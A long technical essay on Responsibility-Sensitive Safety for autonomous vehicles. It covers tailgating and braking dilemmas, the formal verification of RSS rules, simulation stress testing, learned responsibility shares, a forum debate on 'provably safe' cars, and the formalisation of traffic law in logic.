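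A longer gap in front helps protect the AV from being hit from behind, because it lets the AV brake more gently. Suppose the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 25 metres, and the AV travels 10 metres before its own brakes come on. To avoid being hit from behind, the AV must brake at no more than 5.2 m/s², and it can do that without hitting the car ahead only if it started at least 23.6 metres back. From 15 metres back, it would have to brake at 6.7 m/s² to avoid the car ahead, so it can't avoid both crashes by braking. From the 40.4 metres that the earlier example required, it can brake at 4 m/s² and avoid both.

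This is a reason to be wary of RSS limits that allow close following. An AV that commits to braking at 8 m/s², and assumes 10 m/s² for the car ahead, needs a gap of only about 18 metres at this speed. It could comply with RSS and still be unable to avoid both crashes.

The benefit of the longer gap is limited. If the tailgater is looking at a phone and takes two seconds to react, the AV can brake at no more than 2.9 m/s² and needs 69 metres to stop.

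Qi (2024), in *Dilemma of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Longitudinal Mixed Autonomous Vehicles Flow*, studies this choice between hitting the car in front and being hit by the one behind. In a line of vehicles, it becomes what Qi calls a "polylemma", in which one vehicle's violation makes at least one crash between neighbours inevitable. Qi proposes a driving strategy that tolerates human error, in which the AV keeps an extra gap and prepares to brake only moderately. Using recorded traffic, Qi estimates that the risk from human error would fall by 80% if half of all vehicles drove this way. The road would carry fewer vehicles, and how many fewer would depend on the speed of the traffic.

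*Towards Provably Safe Mixed Transportation Systems with Human-driven and Automated Vehicles* (2018) made AVs allow for the people behind them before *Dilemma* did. It looks for a design that is provably safe with any mix of human and automated vehicles. The automated ones may travel in tight platoons to use the road better, but they must leave the margins that human drivers need, including enough time for a slow reaction when a vehicle ahead brakes.

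### How other drivers respond to the gap

Recorded traffic can't show how people would behave around cars that always leave extra room. Some would probably move into it. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cases of a human driver cutting in ahead of a Waymo car with 3,172 cases of one cutting in ahead of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of the Waymo cars and 9.57 metres ahead of the human-driven cars. A similar difference remained when the comparison was limited to cases at similar speeds.

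They suggest two explanations, which could both be true. Drivers may be exploiting a car that they know will give way, or they may have learned that it brakes reliably and so judge the risk to be lower. As evidence of exploitation, they point out that drivers who cut in on a Waymo were going faster relative to it than drivers who cut in on other cars. This evidence seems weak, because a driver who is going faster than the car behind is pulling away from it. Gaps under 5 metres were also rarer ahead of the Waymo cars, at 9.1% of cut-ins against 14.4% for other cars.

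Even a harmless cut-in shortens the gap ahead of the AV. To restore it, the AV has to slow down, which brings the tailgater closer. A hostile driver could cut in and then brake, leaving the AV too little room to brake gently.

A car can also be too cautious. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested the open-source driving software Autoware in 120 runs behind another vehicle. Autoware never hit the vehicle in front, but its median following time was 8.5 seconds, which at 20 m/s would be a gap of 170 metres. The gap is meant to make tailgating less dangerous, but on a busy road several cars could move into it, and the delay might provoke drivers behind to tailgate.

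It isn't clear whether AVs attract tailgaters in general. *A Cooperative Control Framework for CAV Lane Change* (2020) raises the worry that drivers who know an AV is tolerant will follow it too closely, or text behind it. Alhuraish and colleagues cite three earlier studies that found people followed AVs more closely than they followed human drivers. But in the driving-simulator experiment of *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), people spent 18.1% of their following time at short gaps when more of the trucks were automated, compared with 28.5% when fewer were. People may treat a truck differently from a car, and differences between individual drivers were larger than every effect the experiment measured.

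An AV that learned from human drivers could learn to give up the longer gap it needs ahead when another car is close behind. In *The impact of the following vehicles' behaviors on the car-following behaviors*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used drone recordings of a German motorway to compare 1,024 episodes in which the follower was within a second of the driver with 465 in which the follower was at least three seconds back. The tailgated drivers stayed closer to the car in front, although they otherwise drove more cautiously. Dense traffic might explain part of this, since it shortens the gaps both ahead and behind. The researchers matched episodes in which the leading car's speed varied in similar ways, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

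### Warning the driver behind

If the tailgater reacts sooner, the AV can brake harder. In the example above, suppose the AV shows its brake lights half a second before it starts to slow, and the tailgater responds to the lights. His effective delay falls from one second to half a second. The AV can then brake at up to 7 m/s² instead of 5.2 without being hit, and can stop in 10 metres less.

The benefit can extend to vehicles further back. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) explains how a sudden stop leads to pile-ups. Each driver reacts some time after the one in front, and the delays accumulate, so the first follower may stop safely while a later one does not. The paper measures a driver's response time from when the leading vehicle brakes to when the driver reacts, either to seeing it brake or to a warning. A radio warning sent to several vehicles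 at once could therefore shorten the delay for all of them.

An AV can warn people early only if it knows early that it will brake. *V2V-based Collision-avoidance Decision Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles Interacting with Fully Occluded Pedestrians* (2023) describes a car that receives a radio message from another vehicle about a pedestrian its own sensors can't detect. The car applies 40% of its full braking pressure when a collision is six seconds away, partly to lower the risk from any car close behind. Road equipment can help too. *Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* (2019) cites a finding that timers counting down to the end of a green light reduced rear-end crashes during the yellow.

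If an AV lit its brake lights as a warning every time it might have to slow down, drivers behind it would learn to ignore them. Brake lights also do little to deter a driver who is following closely on purpose, and some drivers may take a flash of them as a provocation.

### Moving over or letting the driver pass

If the next lane is clear, the AV can avoid the collision by moving into it, even if the driver behind does nothing, but the lane change takes time. If the pickup behind is travelling at 30 m/s, the AV is travelling at 20 m/s, and the lane change takes four seconds, the AV has to begin while the pickup is still more than 40 metres away. An attentive driver could still slow down from that distance, so the AV will sometimes change lanes to avoid someone who was about to brake.

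The pickup's driver may also choose the same lane at the same moment. Signalling early makes this less likely, since it shows which lane the AV will leave free. The AV must not cut in on another vehicle to escape, because under RSS it would then have created the danger. An emergency swerve can also make the AV lose control. *eRSS-RAMP* (Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2024) cites work showing that this is more likely when a vehicle steers while braking or accelerating.

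On a road with one lane in each direction, the AV can slow down gradually until the driver behind overtakes, or pull over where there is space. Slowing down also lengthens the gap in front. The passengers lose some time, and the AV may encourage the driver behind to overtake where it isn't safe.

Liu and colleagues note that aggressive drivers already tailgate to make people speed up or leave the lane. If AVs always give way, tailgating them will always work. I would still prefer this to a car that doesn't give way, but it could make journeys slow and encourage a dangerous habit.

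A car can at least avoid giving way to everyone. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (Naumann, Lauer and Stiller, 2018) describes a planner that assumes other drivers will cooperate but keeps checking that they do. It starts with a 50% probability that the other driver is behaving as its model predicts. Each time the driver does so, the planner halves the probability that the model is wrong, and each time the driver doesn't, it halves the probability that the model is right. If backing out later would require hard braking, the planner continues only when the probability that the model is right is above 95%. Reaching that threshold from 50% takes four matching observations in a row, and a single mismatch then drops the probability below it again.

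In a simulation of two cars meeting at a narrow stretch of road, the planner detected that the other driver was ignoring it and yielded early, without a sharp manoeuvre. The same approach might help distinguish an inattentive driver behind the car from one who is merely following closely. But the planner's emergency plan is usually to brake fully, which is the wrong response when the danger comes from behind.

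### Pulling forward

Some controllers take account of the car behind all the time. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Nonlocal Flow Modeling of Connected Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes "looking-behind" control, modelled on a driver who accelerates when the car behind suddenly accelerates. The designer has to choose how strongly the car reacts, and a strong reaction lets a tailgater make the car speed up.

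Lin and colleagues extend the original RSS by sometimes requiring a car to speed up. A vehicle that has to change lanes in an emergency can send a radio message to a car ahead in the next lane, which must then accelerate to make room. If that car doesn't cooperate, the sender falls back on rules that don't depend on its cooperation. They have tested the scheme only in simulation, and a real version would have to deal with people who send false messages to clear a path.

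Speeding up matters most for a car that is standing still, since it can't brake more gently and often can't change lane. The following calculation is again an illustration and doesn't come from a published study. An AV has stopped with 10 metres clear ahead, and a car approaches from behind at 15 m/s (34 mph). If the AV accelerates at 3 m/s² over the 10 metres, it reaches √(2 × 3 × 10), or about 7.7 m/s. The closing speed falls from 15 to about 7.3 m/s, and the energy that goes into crushing the two cars falls by about three-quarters.

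The AV needs 2.6 seconds to do this, so it must start when the other car is about 29 metres away. At that distance the driver could still stop if he braked at 7 m/s² within about 0.8 seconds, so the AV has to act before it can determine whether he will. It can still abort the manoeuvre early on. If it needs half a second to react and can brake at 8 m/s², it can roll forward about 5 metres and still stop within the clear space.

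The fifth rule of RSS doesn't require any of this. It covers only manoeuvres that avoid a collision, and here the AV can only make the collision milder.

Pulling forward is an easy choice if the 10 metres ahead are empty road behind a queue. If they are a junction with a red light, the AV would be driving into the path of traffic that has priority, and a side-on crash could be worse than the rear-end one. If they are a pedestrian crossing, the AV might kill a pedestrian to spare its passengers an injury. RSS forbids the AV to enter if that breaks its duty to anyone crossing. If the junction is visibly empty, RSS permits the move but traffic law may not, which raises the question of how to rank the two.

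The AV also has to consider where the impact will push it, because pulling forward protects the passengers best but is the most dangerous manoeuvre for people ahead. Suppose the cars have equal mass, lock together, and then brake at 8 m/s². If the AV stays still, they stop about 3.5 metres further on, well within the clear space. If it pulls forward, the impact comes at the end of the 10 metres and carries both cars another 8 metres, perhaps through the crossing.

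A simpler precaution is to stop a few metres short of a crossing or the car in front. This gives the AV room to roll forward and makes it less likely to hit anyone else if it is struck from behind. The gap also makes queues longer, and an impatient driver may squeeze into it. A hostile driver could also rush up behind a waiting AV and brake at the last moment to make it move forward. An AV that would cross a red light to escape is more vulnerable to this tactic than one that only uses the space before the stop line.

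### Who is at fault

Courts generally start from the same assumption as RSS. Many US states presume that the driver behind was negligent, but let that driver show otherwise. *A Study of the Minimum Safe Distance* (2020) mentions the usual exception, a lead vehicle that stopped suddenly.

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, requires drivers to leave enough room for a sudden stop by the car ahead and not to brake abruptly themselves unless safety requires it. German law imposes similar duties. Germany also fines motorway drivers who follow less than 0.9 seconds behind, according to Liu and colleagues. The tailgater in the first example, at half a second, would be well below that limit.

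When a driver brakes hard for no good reason, many courts can divide the fault. If a court assigns 30% of it to the driver in front, who has lost £10,000, that driver recovers £7,000. RSS does not divide fault. It limits how hard the lead car may brake, whatever the reason, so an AV could brake at just under the maximum on an empty road to punish a tailgater, and the tailgater would still be responsible under RSS. A specification that matched the law would have to require a reason for hard braking and cover honest mistakes, such as braking for a plastic bag that the car mistook for an animal.

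Fault rules can also give a manufacturer the wrong incentive. If the AV brakes gently to spare a tailgater and touches the car in front, the manufacturer will probably have to pay, but if it brakes hard and the tailgater hits it, the tailgater's insurer probably will. A company that cared only about liability would therefore program hard braking, even where gentle braking made injuries less likely.

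*Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to learn from driving data how road users share the duty to avoid a collision in different situations, rather than assigning it all to one driver. The AV uses the learned shares to limit its own actions, so it doesn't have to assume the worst about everyone. Investigators could also use them to analyse unsafe driving afterwards. For a tailgated car, this method might produce a modest duty to brake gently where there is room. But the data can only show how drivers share the duty now, and a court may not consider that reasonable.

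## Machine checks, simulations and criticism of the proofs

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved the theorems of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) by hand, and some of the proofs are only sketches. Readers tend to fill the gaps without noticing. A *theorem prover* is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from a stated definition or an earlier step, so restating RSS in a form that a theorem prover can check is a good way to find what the original left vague.

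*Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) restates the basic rules for any finite number of cars on a straight road. The rules are precise enough to enter into theorem provers such as PVS or Lean, but the paper does not carry out the proofs.

### What the restatement found

The most serious problem is outdated information. RSS gives a car time to respond to danger, but it assumes that the car knows everyone's current position and speed. Real sensors and computers lag a little. Roohi and colleagues argue that some cars will crash if they keep the original safe distance but calculate it from old readings. Their argument is informal, but an example shows why it is plausible.

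In the earlier case of two cars at 20 m/s, the safe distance was 40.4 metres. If the AV's picture of the road is half a second old and the AV then uses its full half-second response time, it starts to brake one second after the gap became unsafe. The formula requires 56.5 metres for a one-second delay, so in the worst case the AV is about 16 metres too close.

The obvious repair is to count the age of the data as part of the response time. Lin and colleagues do something similar in their extended RSS for cars that communicate by radio, adding a communication delay of half a millisecond to a reaction time of 0.83 seconds. The delay could be much longer for a car that runs some of its driving functions on outside computers, as in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*. Roohi and colleagues doubt that the repair is simple, because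 the rules limit a car's acceleration only once it has detected the danger. A car that hasn't detected it yet may be accelerating harder than the formula allows for, so any repair would need its own proof.

The wording of the 2017 rules also causes problems. Roohi and colleagues read them to mean that a car that has stopped in response to danger may never move forward again, and that a lead car that has stopped may never slow down again once it sets off. The inductive proof needs neither ban, since it allows a stopped car to leave once the gap is safe. A human reader will probably guess what the rule was meant to say, but a programmer who implemented it exactly might build a car that never moves again after stopping for danger.

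The way RSS assigns blame also has a gap. RSS looks back to the last safe moment before the danger, but if the danger begins exactly at some instant and every earlier instant was safe, there is no last safe moment, just as there is no largest number below 1. RSS would then have no starting point for deciding who failed to respond. The restated definition works whether or not there is a last safe moment, and Roohi and colleagues leave open whether the case without one can occur.

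They then set five problems for automatic tools:

1. Prove or disprove that no cars collide if everyone complies.
2. Do the same when sensor readings are slightly wrong.
3. Show that cars can follow the rules at all.
4. Show that they still can when they deviate slightly from their intended paths.
5. Show that every collision has at least one responsible party.

The third and fourth are included because a rule that nobody can satisfy would otherwise count as perfectly safe. A rule under which no car ever moves would still pass both, so Roohi and colleagues suggest adding further conditions, such as that every car keeps making progress along the road. The fifth matters most to the claim that a car never *causes* a collision. The definitions imply that a compliant car is never responsible for a collision, but not that somebody always is. Delay makes the latter harder to show, because two cars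 with readings of different ages may disagree about when the danger began.

Roohi and colleagues looked at nine model checkers, programs that automatically examine every possible behaviour of a system, and found that none could express these problems because none could represent delays of this kind or the required tolerance for error.

### A logic for manoeuvres

Four years later, according to Hasuo, the proofs were still not in a form that a machine could check. His own proof of the single-lane rule is also by hand. He recommended theorem provers that a person can guide, such as KeYmaera X. He also noted that an RSS condition works like a precondition in a *program logic*, a system for proving that a program will behave properly if certain things are true when it starts.

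*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes such a logic for driving, called dFHL. It extends Floyd–Hoare logic, a classic method for reasoning about programs, with differential equations that describe motion. Its statements have the form

{*P*} *α* {*Q*} : *S*,

which means that if *P* is true at the start, the manoeuvre *α* will come to an end, *Q* will be true when it does, and *S* will be true throughout.

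The single-lane rule fits this form. *P* is the condition that the gap exceeds the safe distance, *α* is the proper response, *Q* is that the AV has stopped, and *S* is that the cars haven't touched. One can prove the statement in two parts, the response time and then the braking, if some condition in the middle links them. A suitable condition is that, when the AV starts to brake, the gap is positive and larger than

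*v*₁²/(2*b*) − *u*₁²/(2*B*),

where *v*₁ and *u*₁ are the speeds of the AV and the lead car at that moment. In the earlier example, the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² while the AV spends half a second accelerating at 2 m/s². The AV is then travelling at 21 m/s and the lead car at 16 m/s, and the gap has shrunk from 40.375 to 39.125 metres. The middle condition requires 21²/8 − 16²/16, which is also 39.125. The safe distance is therefore exactly the starting gap at which the second part of the proof can take over from the first.

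Splitting the proof saves little work for two cars in one lane, but it makes harder manoeuvres manageable. dFHL's developers used it to derive a rule for pulling over, where *Q* can require the car to stop at the desired position. The rule then guarantees that the car reaches that position without hitting anyone, so the car can't satisfy it by standing still. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the same logic to junctions.

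*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models RSS in differential dynamic logic. In this logic, a small program can leave choices open and repeat any number of times while the cars move according to differential equations. A proof about such a program covers every drive it could produce, however long. The study uses the logic to express whether RSS is optimal as well as correct.

Hasuo calls proved rules "common assets of humankind" because nobody will have to prove them again. That is true of the mathematics, but whether a proof applies to real cars depends on its definitions. If the person who wrote them had assumed instant knowledge of other cars, a theorem prover would still have accepted the proof, but it would have been valid only for cars with that knowledge.

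### Searching for crashes that are the car's fault

Simulation can help show what a particular driving policy will do, which a proof about RSS does not. In *adaptive stress testing*, a learning algorithm controls the simulated pedestrians and the errors in the car's sensors, and searches for the most likely crash. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the algorithm often produces crashes that no driver could prevent, such as a pedestrian running into a stationary car. They changed its reward so that a crash counted only if the car had broken the RSS rules for more than a set share of the run.

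They compared the two versions on a simulated car approaching a crossing with one pedestrian, taking 1,000 runs from each. With the original reward, the car wasn't at fault in the most common type of crash. With the RSS reward, the car broke the rules at some point in every run that ended in a crash, and in most of those runs it did so for more than a quarter of the time. In one of them, sensor errors led the car to drive straight on when the pedestrian walked out in front of it.

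The same study tried rewarding failures that differed from earlier ones, without using RSS. In a scene with two cars and two pedestrians, the original search returned 25 failures, all caused by a pedestrian. The search that rewarded variety returned 15 failures caused by a pedestrian, 4 in which the first car was at fault for coming too close to a pedestrian, and 6 in which the second car came too close to the first.

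RSS is a convenient way to assign blame, but a search that relies on it will overlook any collision in which the car's actions count as proper under RSS. In one of the study's examples, the car brakes hard and the pedestrian still collides with its front corner, but everything the car did is proper under RSS. An engineer who discards such runs won't find out whether a careful driver would have slowed down sooner. Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero because their simulated car reacts instantly, and they warn that the values chosen for the RSS limits affect which failures the search finds.

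*ScenePilot* (2026) looks instead for crashes that were physically avoidable. It treats RSS distances as deliberately cautious. This caution is useful for a safety guarantee but unhelpful in a search for hard cases, because a car that is closer than the safe distance may still be able to avoid a crash. *ScenePilot* replaces these distances with ones at the limit of what physics allows, and trains a generator to produce scenes in which a crash is avoidable but the tested policy fails. Such a search could find avoidable crashes in which the car would not be at fault under RSS.

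### A planner built on extended RSS

Lin and colleagues use RSS inside the planner, so it shapes the car's path from the start. In their simulation, the car merges onto a road where a nearby vehicle is speeding up from 16 to 22 m/s. They tested their planner with and without the other vehicle's cooperation and compared it with two existing planners. The better of the existing planners merged in 160 metres and 12.8 seconds. The new planner with cooperation took 75 metres and 3.4 seconds, which gives the paper's headline improvements of 53.0% and 73.5%.

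Without cooperation it took 128 metres and 4.8 seconds, so it saved only 20% of the distance but still saved 63% of the time. It also reached about 30 m/s, well above the other vehicle's target speed of 22 m/s. For the next few years, most vehicles that an AV meets at a merge will have human drivers who can't receive its radio requests, so the figures without cooperation are more useful.

They also simulated an emergency in which a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly while a line of vehicles approaches in the next lane. One existing planner changed lanes and forced the line to slow from 22.2 to 8.3 m/s in three seconds. Such hard braking can cause rear-end collisions. With the new planner and cooperation, the line's lead vehicle began slowing earlier and braked more gently.

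### Learning limits and responsibilities from human drivers

RSS does not set values for its limits, and some researchers have looked for suitable ones in recordings of traffic. Lin and colleagues describe studies that used HighD, a collection of motorway recordings, to choose limits that would allow thorough safety checks without holding up traffic. For reaction time, Lin and colleagues use 0.83 seconds, an average from AV trials in California. The proof needs the longest response time that can occur, so an average is unsuitable.

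A version called RSS_X replaces the assumption that the AV accelerates as hard as it can during the response time with the acceleration the AV had a moment earlier, and adds a small gap for standing traffic. At a steady 20 m/s that acceleration is zero, so the safe distance in the example falls from 40.4 metres to 35 metres plus the small gap. This seems reasonable if the AV is also required not to speed up during its response time; otherwise the proof no longer covers it.

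A margin that works for predicting traffic may not work as a safety rule. *SafeCast*, which predicts how other vehicles will move, uses a sideways margin of 1 metre on highways. Two lorries 2.55 metres wide, driving in the centres of adjacent 3.5-metre lanes, are only 0.95 metres apart. A prediction system can tolerate some false alarms of this kind, but if RSS used that margin, the lorries could not legally drive side by side.

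Cosner and colleagues learned how drivers share responsibility. Their safety margin is the smallest distance between two cars over the next second if both coasted, minus 0.4 metres. The margin may shrink, but only at a rate that falls to zero as the margin does. Each car must contribute half of what this requires, plus an adjustment that is positive for the car with more responsibility and negative for the one with less. The two adjustments must add up to at least zero, so that the cars together always contribute enough. As with RSS, safety is guaranteed only if everybody does their part.

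A neural network learned the adjustments from recordings in Boston's Seaport district. It assigned more responsibility to a car behind than to the car in front, and more to a car waiting at a junction than to one already crossing. To test the result, Cosner and colleagues made a human-like driving model reckless by adding 1 m/s² to its acceleration, and let each of three rules correct it in 120 ten-second scenes.

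| | Assume the worst of others | Split the duty evenly | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule violations in recorded human driving | 43.99% | 8.13% | 9.51% |
| Safety violations in simulation | 0.83% | 2.50% | 0.83% |
| Time spent off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Score for distance covered | 290.2 | 309.2 | 307.8 |

The learned shares did as well on safety as the worst-case rule and covered almost as much distance as the even split. However, if the safety percentages are fractions of the 120 scenes, 0.83% is one scene and 2.5% is three. A difference of two scenes is weak evidence that learning the shares makes a car safer than splitting the duty evenly.

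Cosner and colleagues also used the shares to analyse two crashes. In the first, one car ran into the back of another at a junction, and they blamed the car behind. In the second, a car turned onto a road ahead of another car, which kept accelerating and hit it. They consider the turn irresponsible but hold the accelerating driver ultimately to blame, though they acknowledge that their reading is subjective. Under RSS, the turning car could well be to blame instead if it left too little room, since its entry would have created the danger.

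Their model left out pedestrians. It also left out pairs of vehicles whose directions differed by more than 100 degrees, because the recordings didn't mark which way each lane runs. It therefore learned nothing about sharing responsibility with a driver coming the wrong way.

### When the simulated people are wrong

A simulation's results depend on how the simulated people behave. In the stress tests, the search algorithm chooses how the pedestrians speed up and slow down, and it loses more reward the further each choice is from what a statistical model treats as typical. The "most likely" crash it finds is therefore the most likely according to that model, and real pedestrians may behave quite differently.

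The tailgater in the earlier example is 10 metres behind an AV at 20 m/s. If he reacts within one second, the AV can brake at up to 5.2 m/s² without being hit. A simulator in which every driver reacts within one second will therefore produce no crashes when the AV brakes at 5 m/s², however many times it is run. But if one real tailgater in fifty is looking at a phone and takes two seconds to react, about one such stop in fifty will end in a crash. More runs would reduce random error, but they wouldn't correct the assumed reaction time.

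A simulated crash still reveals a real weakness if the pedestrian did something that a real pedestrian might do, however rarely. But a simulation without crashes means little unless the simulated people do dangerous things about as often as real ones. This favours stress testing over the merging comparison, in which Lin and colleagues chose how the other vehicle would behave and measured how well their planner coped.

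### The dispute over "provably safe" cars

In 2024 David Manheim posted *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* on LessWrong, a discussion forum. He defended "provably safe AI", the idea that developers should prove mathematically that AI systems meet safety requirements. He was responding to the criticism that proofs are useless in the messy physical world.

His design starts with a small operating-system core that can't deadlock or overflow its memory, a kind that programmers have already verified. Engineers then estimate how often the sensors will fail, as they do for other hardware. Finally, simple verified code checks the commands from the neural network that drives the car and blocks any that would break RSS. He argues that if all of this works, the risk that the car causes a collision has a proven limit.

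The first version of the post made a stronger claim, that if all cars followed RSS, they would only "have" accidents when their sensors were wrong. A commenter whom Manheim addresses as Oliver called this plainly false, because the road might be more slippery than the car estimated, or the software might misread its layout. Oliver argued that RSS rules out crashes only in "an extremely simplified toy world", and that the hard part is getting from there to actual streets.

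Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, other illegal acts, and acts of God such as meteors and lightning. Oliver was right about the original sentence. The problem Roohi and colleagues found is another counterexample, because its sensors are accurate but late. Manheim said in the discussion that he had read the RSS proof but had not worked through it in detail.

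Oliver also said, wrongly, that the RSS rules don't mention pedestrians. Another commenter pointed to a passage about children on Mobileye's web page, and the 2017 paper has a section on pedestrians. Oliver also objected that the proof assumes pedestrians follow RSS too. This objection defeats the claim that nobody will be hit, which Manheim later withdrew. Manheim continued to defend the claim that the car won't be to blame, which holds if the car follows its own rules.

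But Oliver doubted even this narrower claim, because he thought RSS could permit very reckless driving near pedestrians if its assumptions about them were wrong. This objection survives, since the speed RSS allows past a row of parked vans depends on the assumed speed of a child running out from behind them, and the formulas work with any value. Manheim can reply that the law also excuses drivers who hit people they couldn't have expected. But a court decides what the driver should have expected after the crash, whereas the builder of an AV has to choose the child's assumed speed beforehand.

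#### What counts as the cause

Another commenter asked who causes a crash when a car slides on oil. If somebody poured the oil to make cars crash, that person caused it. If the oil spilled from a lorry that tipped over by accident, perhaps the lorry's driver did. If the car slid on ice instead, nobody caused the weather, but the city could have salted the road earlier. Asking only whether the car could have avoided the crash would end this search for causes, but the commenter considers that test too strict, because even a car that crashes after a vandal hides a stop sign might have recognised the junction as risky.

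Under RSS, whoever broke one of its rules is responsible for the crash. This avoids the chain but gives an odd result on slippery roads. The proper response requires the AV to brake at a committed minimum rate, so an AV that slides and brakes less hard has broken the rule and would be responsible even if the oil had spilled a second before. One could lower the committed rate in bad weather. If the AV can only brake and accelerate at 1 m/s², and the car ahead has better tyres and can brake at 2 m/s², the safe distance at 20 m/s is about 120 metres, three times the distance on a dry road. The AV can keep that gap if it knows the road is slippery, but not if it finds out only when it brakes, and RSS has no rule for whether it should have known. The commenter's point therefore still holds for causes outside the model, although RSS gives a clear answer in many ordinary crashes between two cars.

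Manheim had a more general reply to critics who wanted a guarantee against all harm. He wrote that if a system is safe only when nothing bad can happen around it, the only safe AI would be a "universal dictator" with enough power to control every outcome. This is a good argument against demanding absolute safety, which a boxed-in car can't have anyway, but it doesn't help decide which harms a car must prevent when it can.

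#### Whether simple code can supervise the driver

One commenter doubted that simple code could supervise a neural network, arguing that the code would either block so many commands that the car couldn't drive well or allow commands that nobody could prove were safe. Manheim answered that most of RSS reduces to simple checks on speed and distance. He conceded that the fifth rule, the duty to evade, is the hardest to enforce, but said that the guarantee of not being at fault doesn't generally depend on it.

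For a car following another in a lane, the single-lane proof supports Manheim. But an AV without the fifth rule would have no duty to get out of the path of a driver coming the wrong way, although it would still brake for him. Manheim would want the AV to move aside even if it then hit a stationary object or a different car, as long as this reduced the damage. RSS forbids a manoeuvre that breaks the AV's duty to the driver of that other car, so a proof of compliance with RSS could not guarantee the behaviour he wants.

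#### Safety in an open world

The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich made the most far-reaching objection, concluding that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". A car can drive cautiously when its system is uncertain about an object, but only if the system detects that uncertainty. Engineers can measure uncertainty about familiar kinds of object. For an unfamiliar kind, the system's internal representation has to separate it from the known ones, and Dietterich believes nobody can guarantee that it will. Predicting movement has the same problem, because toddlers, deer and kangaroos all move differently and companies keep selling new kinds of personal transport.

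Manheim agreed with this as a general statement but denied that it affects the narrower aim of building cars that don't cause accidents. He compared that aim to securing software, where programmers can prove that code has no memory overflows even though a fraudster may still talk an employee into revealing a password.

The comparison works for the planning rules. Someone can prove that a car makes the right decision given a correct picture of the road, whatever else might go wrong. It works less well for the whole car, because Manheim's proven limit on risk also depends on a failure rate for perception. Suppose two sensor systems each miss one vehicle in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same vehicle only once in 100 million. But if both systems miss strangely shaped trailers, they will fail together whenever one appears, and engineers can't reliably estimate how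 often this will happen with objects that nobody has thought of. Dietterich's objection therefore still applies to the claim about the whole car, though not to the theorem.

Dietterich also recommended Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, which treats safety as something an organisation has to keep maintaining. Somebody must monitor the cars after release, investigate near misses and update the design. In his summary, the biggest threat is often budget cuts, layoffs and staff turnover among the people who do this work.

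Dietterich suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", and Manheim changed the title of his post to match. Dietterich also suggested measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. By this measure, a car that continually estimated its tyres' grip would be an improvement on one that assumed a dry road, even if both relied on the same theorem.

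## Turning traffic law into logic

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) consists of rules that engineers wrote for machines. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022) point out in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that RSS has no legal basis, because it doesn't derive from any country's traffic law. An AV must also obey the traffic code, which legislators wrote for people, who can usually judge what "sufficient distance" means on a wet evening. Before a computer can check a drive against the code, somebody has to restate each rule in quantities the computer can measure.

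### From a treaty article to a formula

In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Rizaldi and Althoff restated five motorway rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, including one on following distance, along with the convention's exemption for emergency vehicles. They wrote the rules in the language of Isabelle, a theorem prover. They chose the convention because many countries have ratified it.

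Rizaldi (2019), in *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, quotes Article 13(5), the duty mentioned earlier to leave room for a sudden stop. The article requires a "sufficient distance" but gives no number.

Rizaldi and Althoff assume that a black box records the position, orientation, speed and acceleration of the AV and the vehicles around it, the lanes they occupy, and whether their brake lights are on. They use the positions to define "in front" and "in the same lane". They define the gap between two vehicles as "sufficient" if some of it would remain after both braked to a stop, starting at the same moment and braking equally hard.

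**The formula.** Write *g* for the gap, *v* for the AV's speed, *u* for the speed of the vehicle in front and *b* for the braking rate they share. The slower of the two to stop takes max(*v*, *u*)/*b* seconds, and the remaining gap is

*r* = *g* + (*u* − *v*) × max(*v*, *u*)/*b*.

The rule is then that, at every moment of the drive, if a vehicle is the closest one ahead in the AV's lane, *r* must be greater than zero.

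A drive contains infinitely many moments, so a computer can't test them one by one. Rizaldi and Althoff divide the record into a finite list of events, each either a stretch of smooth motion or an instantaneous change, such as brake lights coming on. The checking procedure tests the starting state, then the first event, then repeats on the rest of the list. They proved a procedure of this kind correct for their brake-light rule but report no run on real drives, so the record below is invented. In it, the AV holds 30 m/s while the car ahead brakes at 5 m/s², and *b* is 8 m/s².

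| Time | AV's speed | Lead car's speed | Gap | Remaining gap *r* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 45 m | 45 m | Complies |
| 1 s | 30 m/s | 25 m/s | 42.5 m | 23.75 m | Complies |
| 2 s | 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 35 m | −2.5 m | Violates |

The last result is wrong, even under the rule's own assumptions. The lead car needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and the AV needs 56.25 metres to stop from 30 m/s, so the AV would stop with 3.75 metres to spare. The formula is wrong because it keeps decelerating the lead car after it has stopped, which moves it 6.25 metres backwards.

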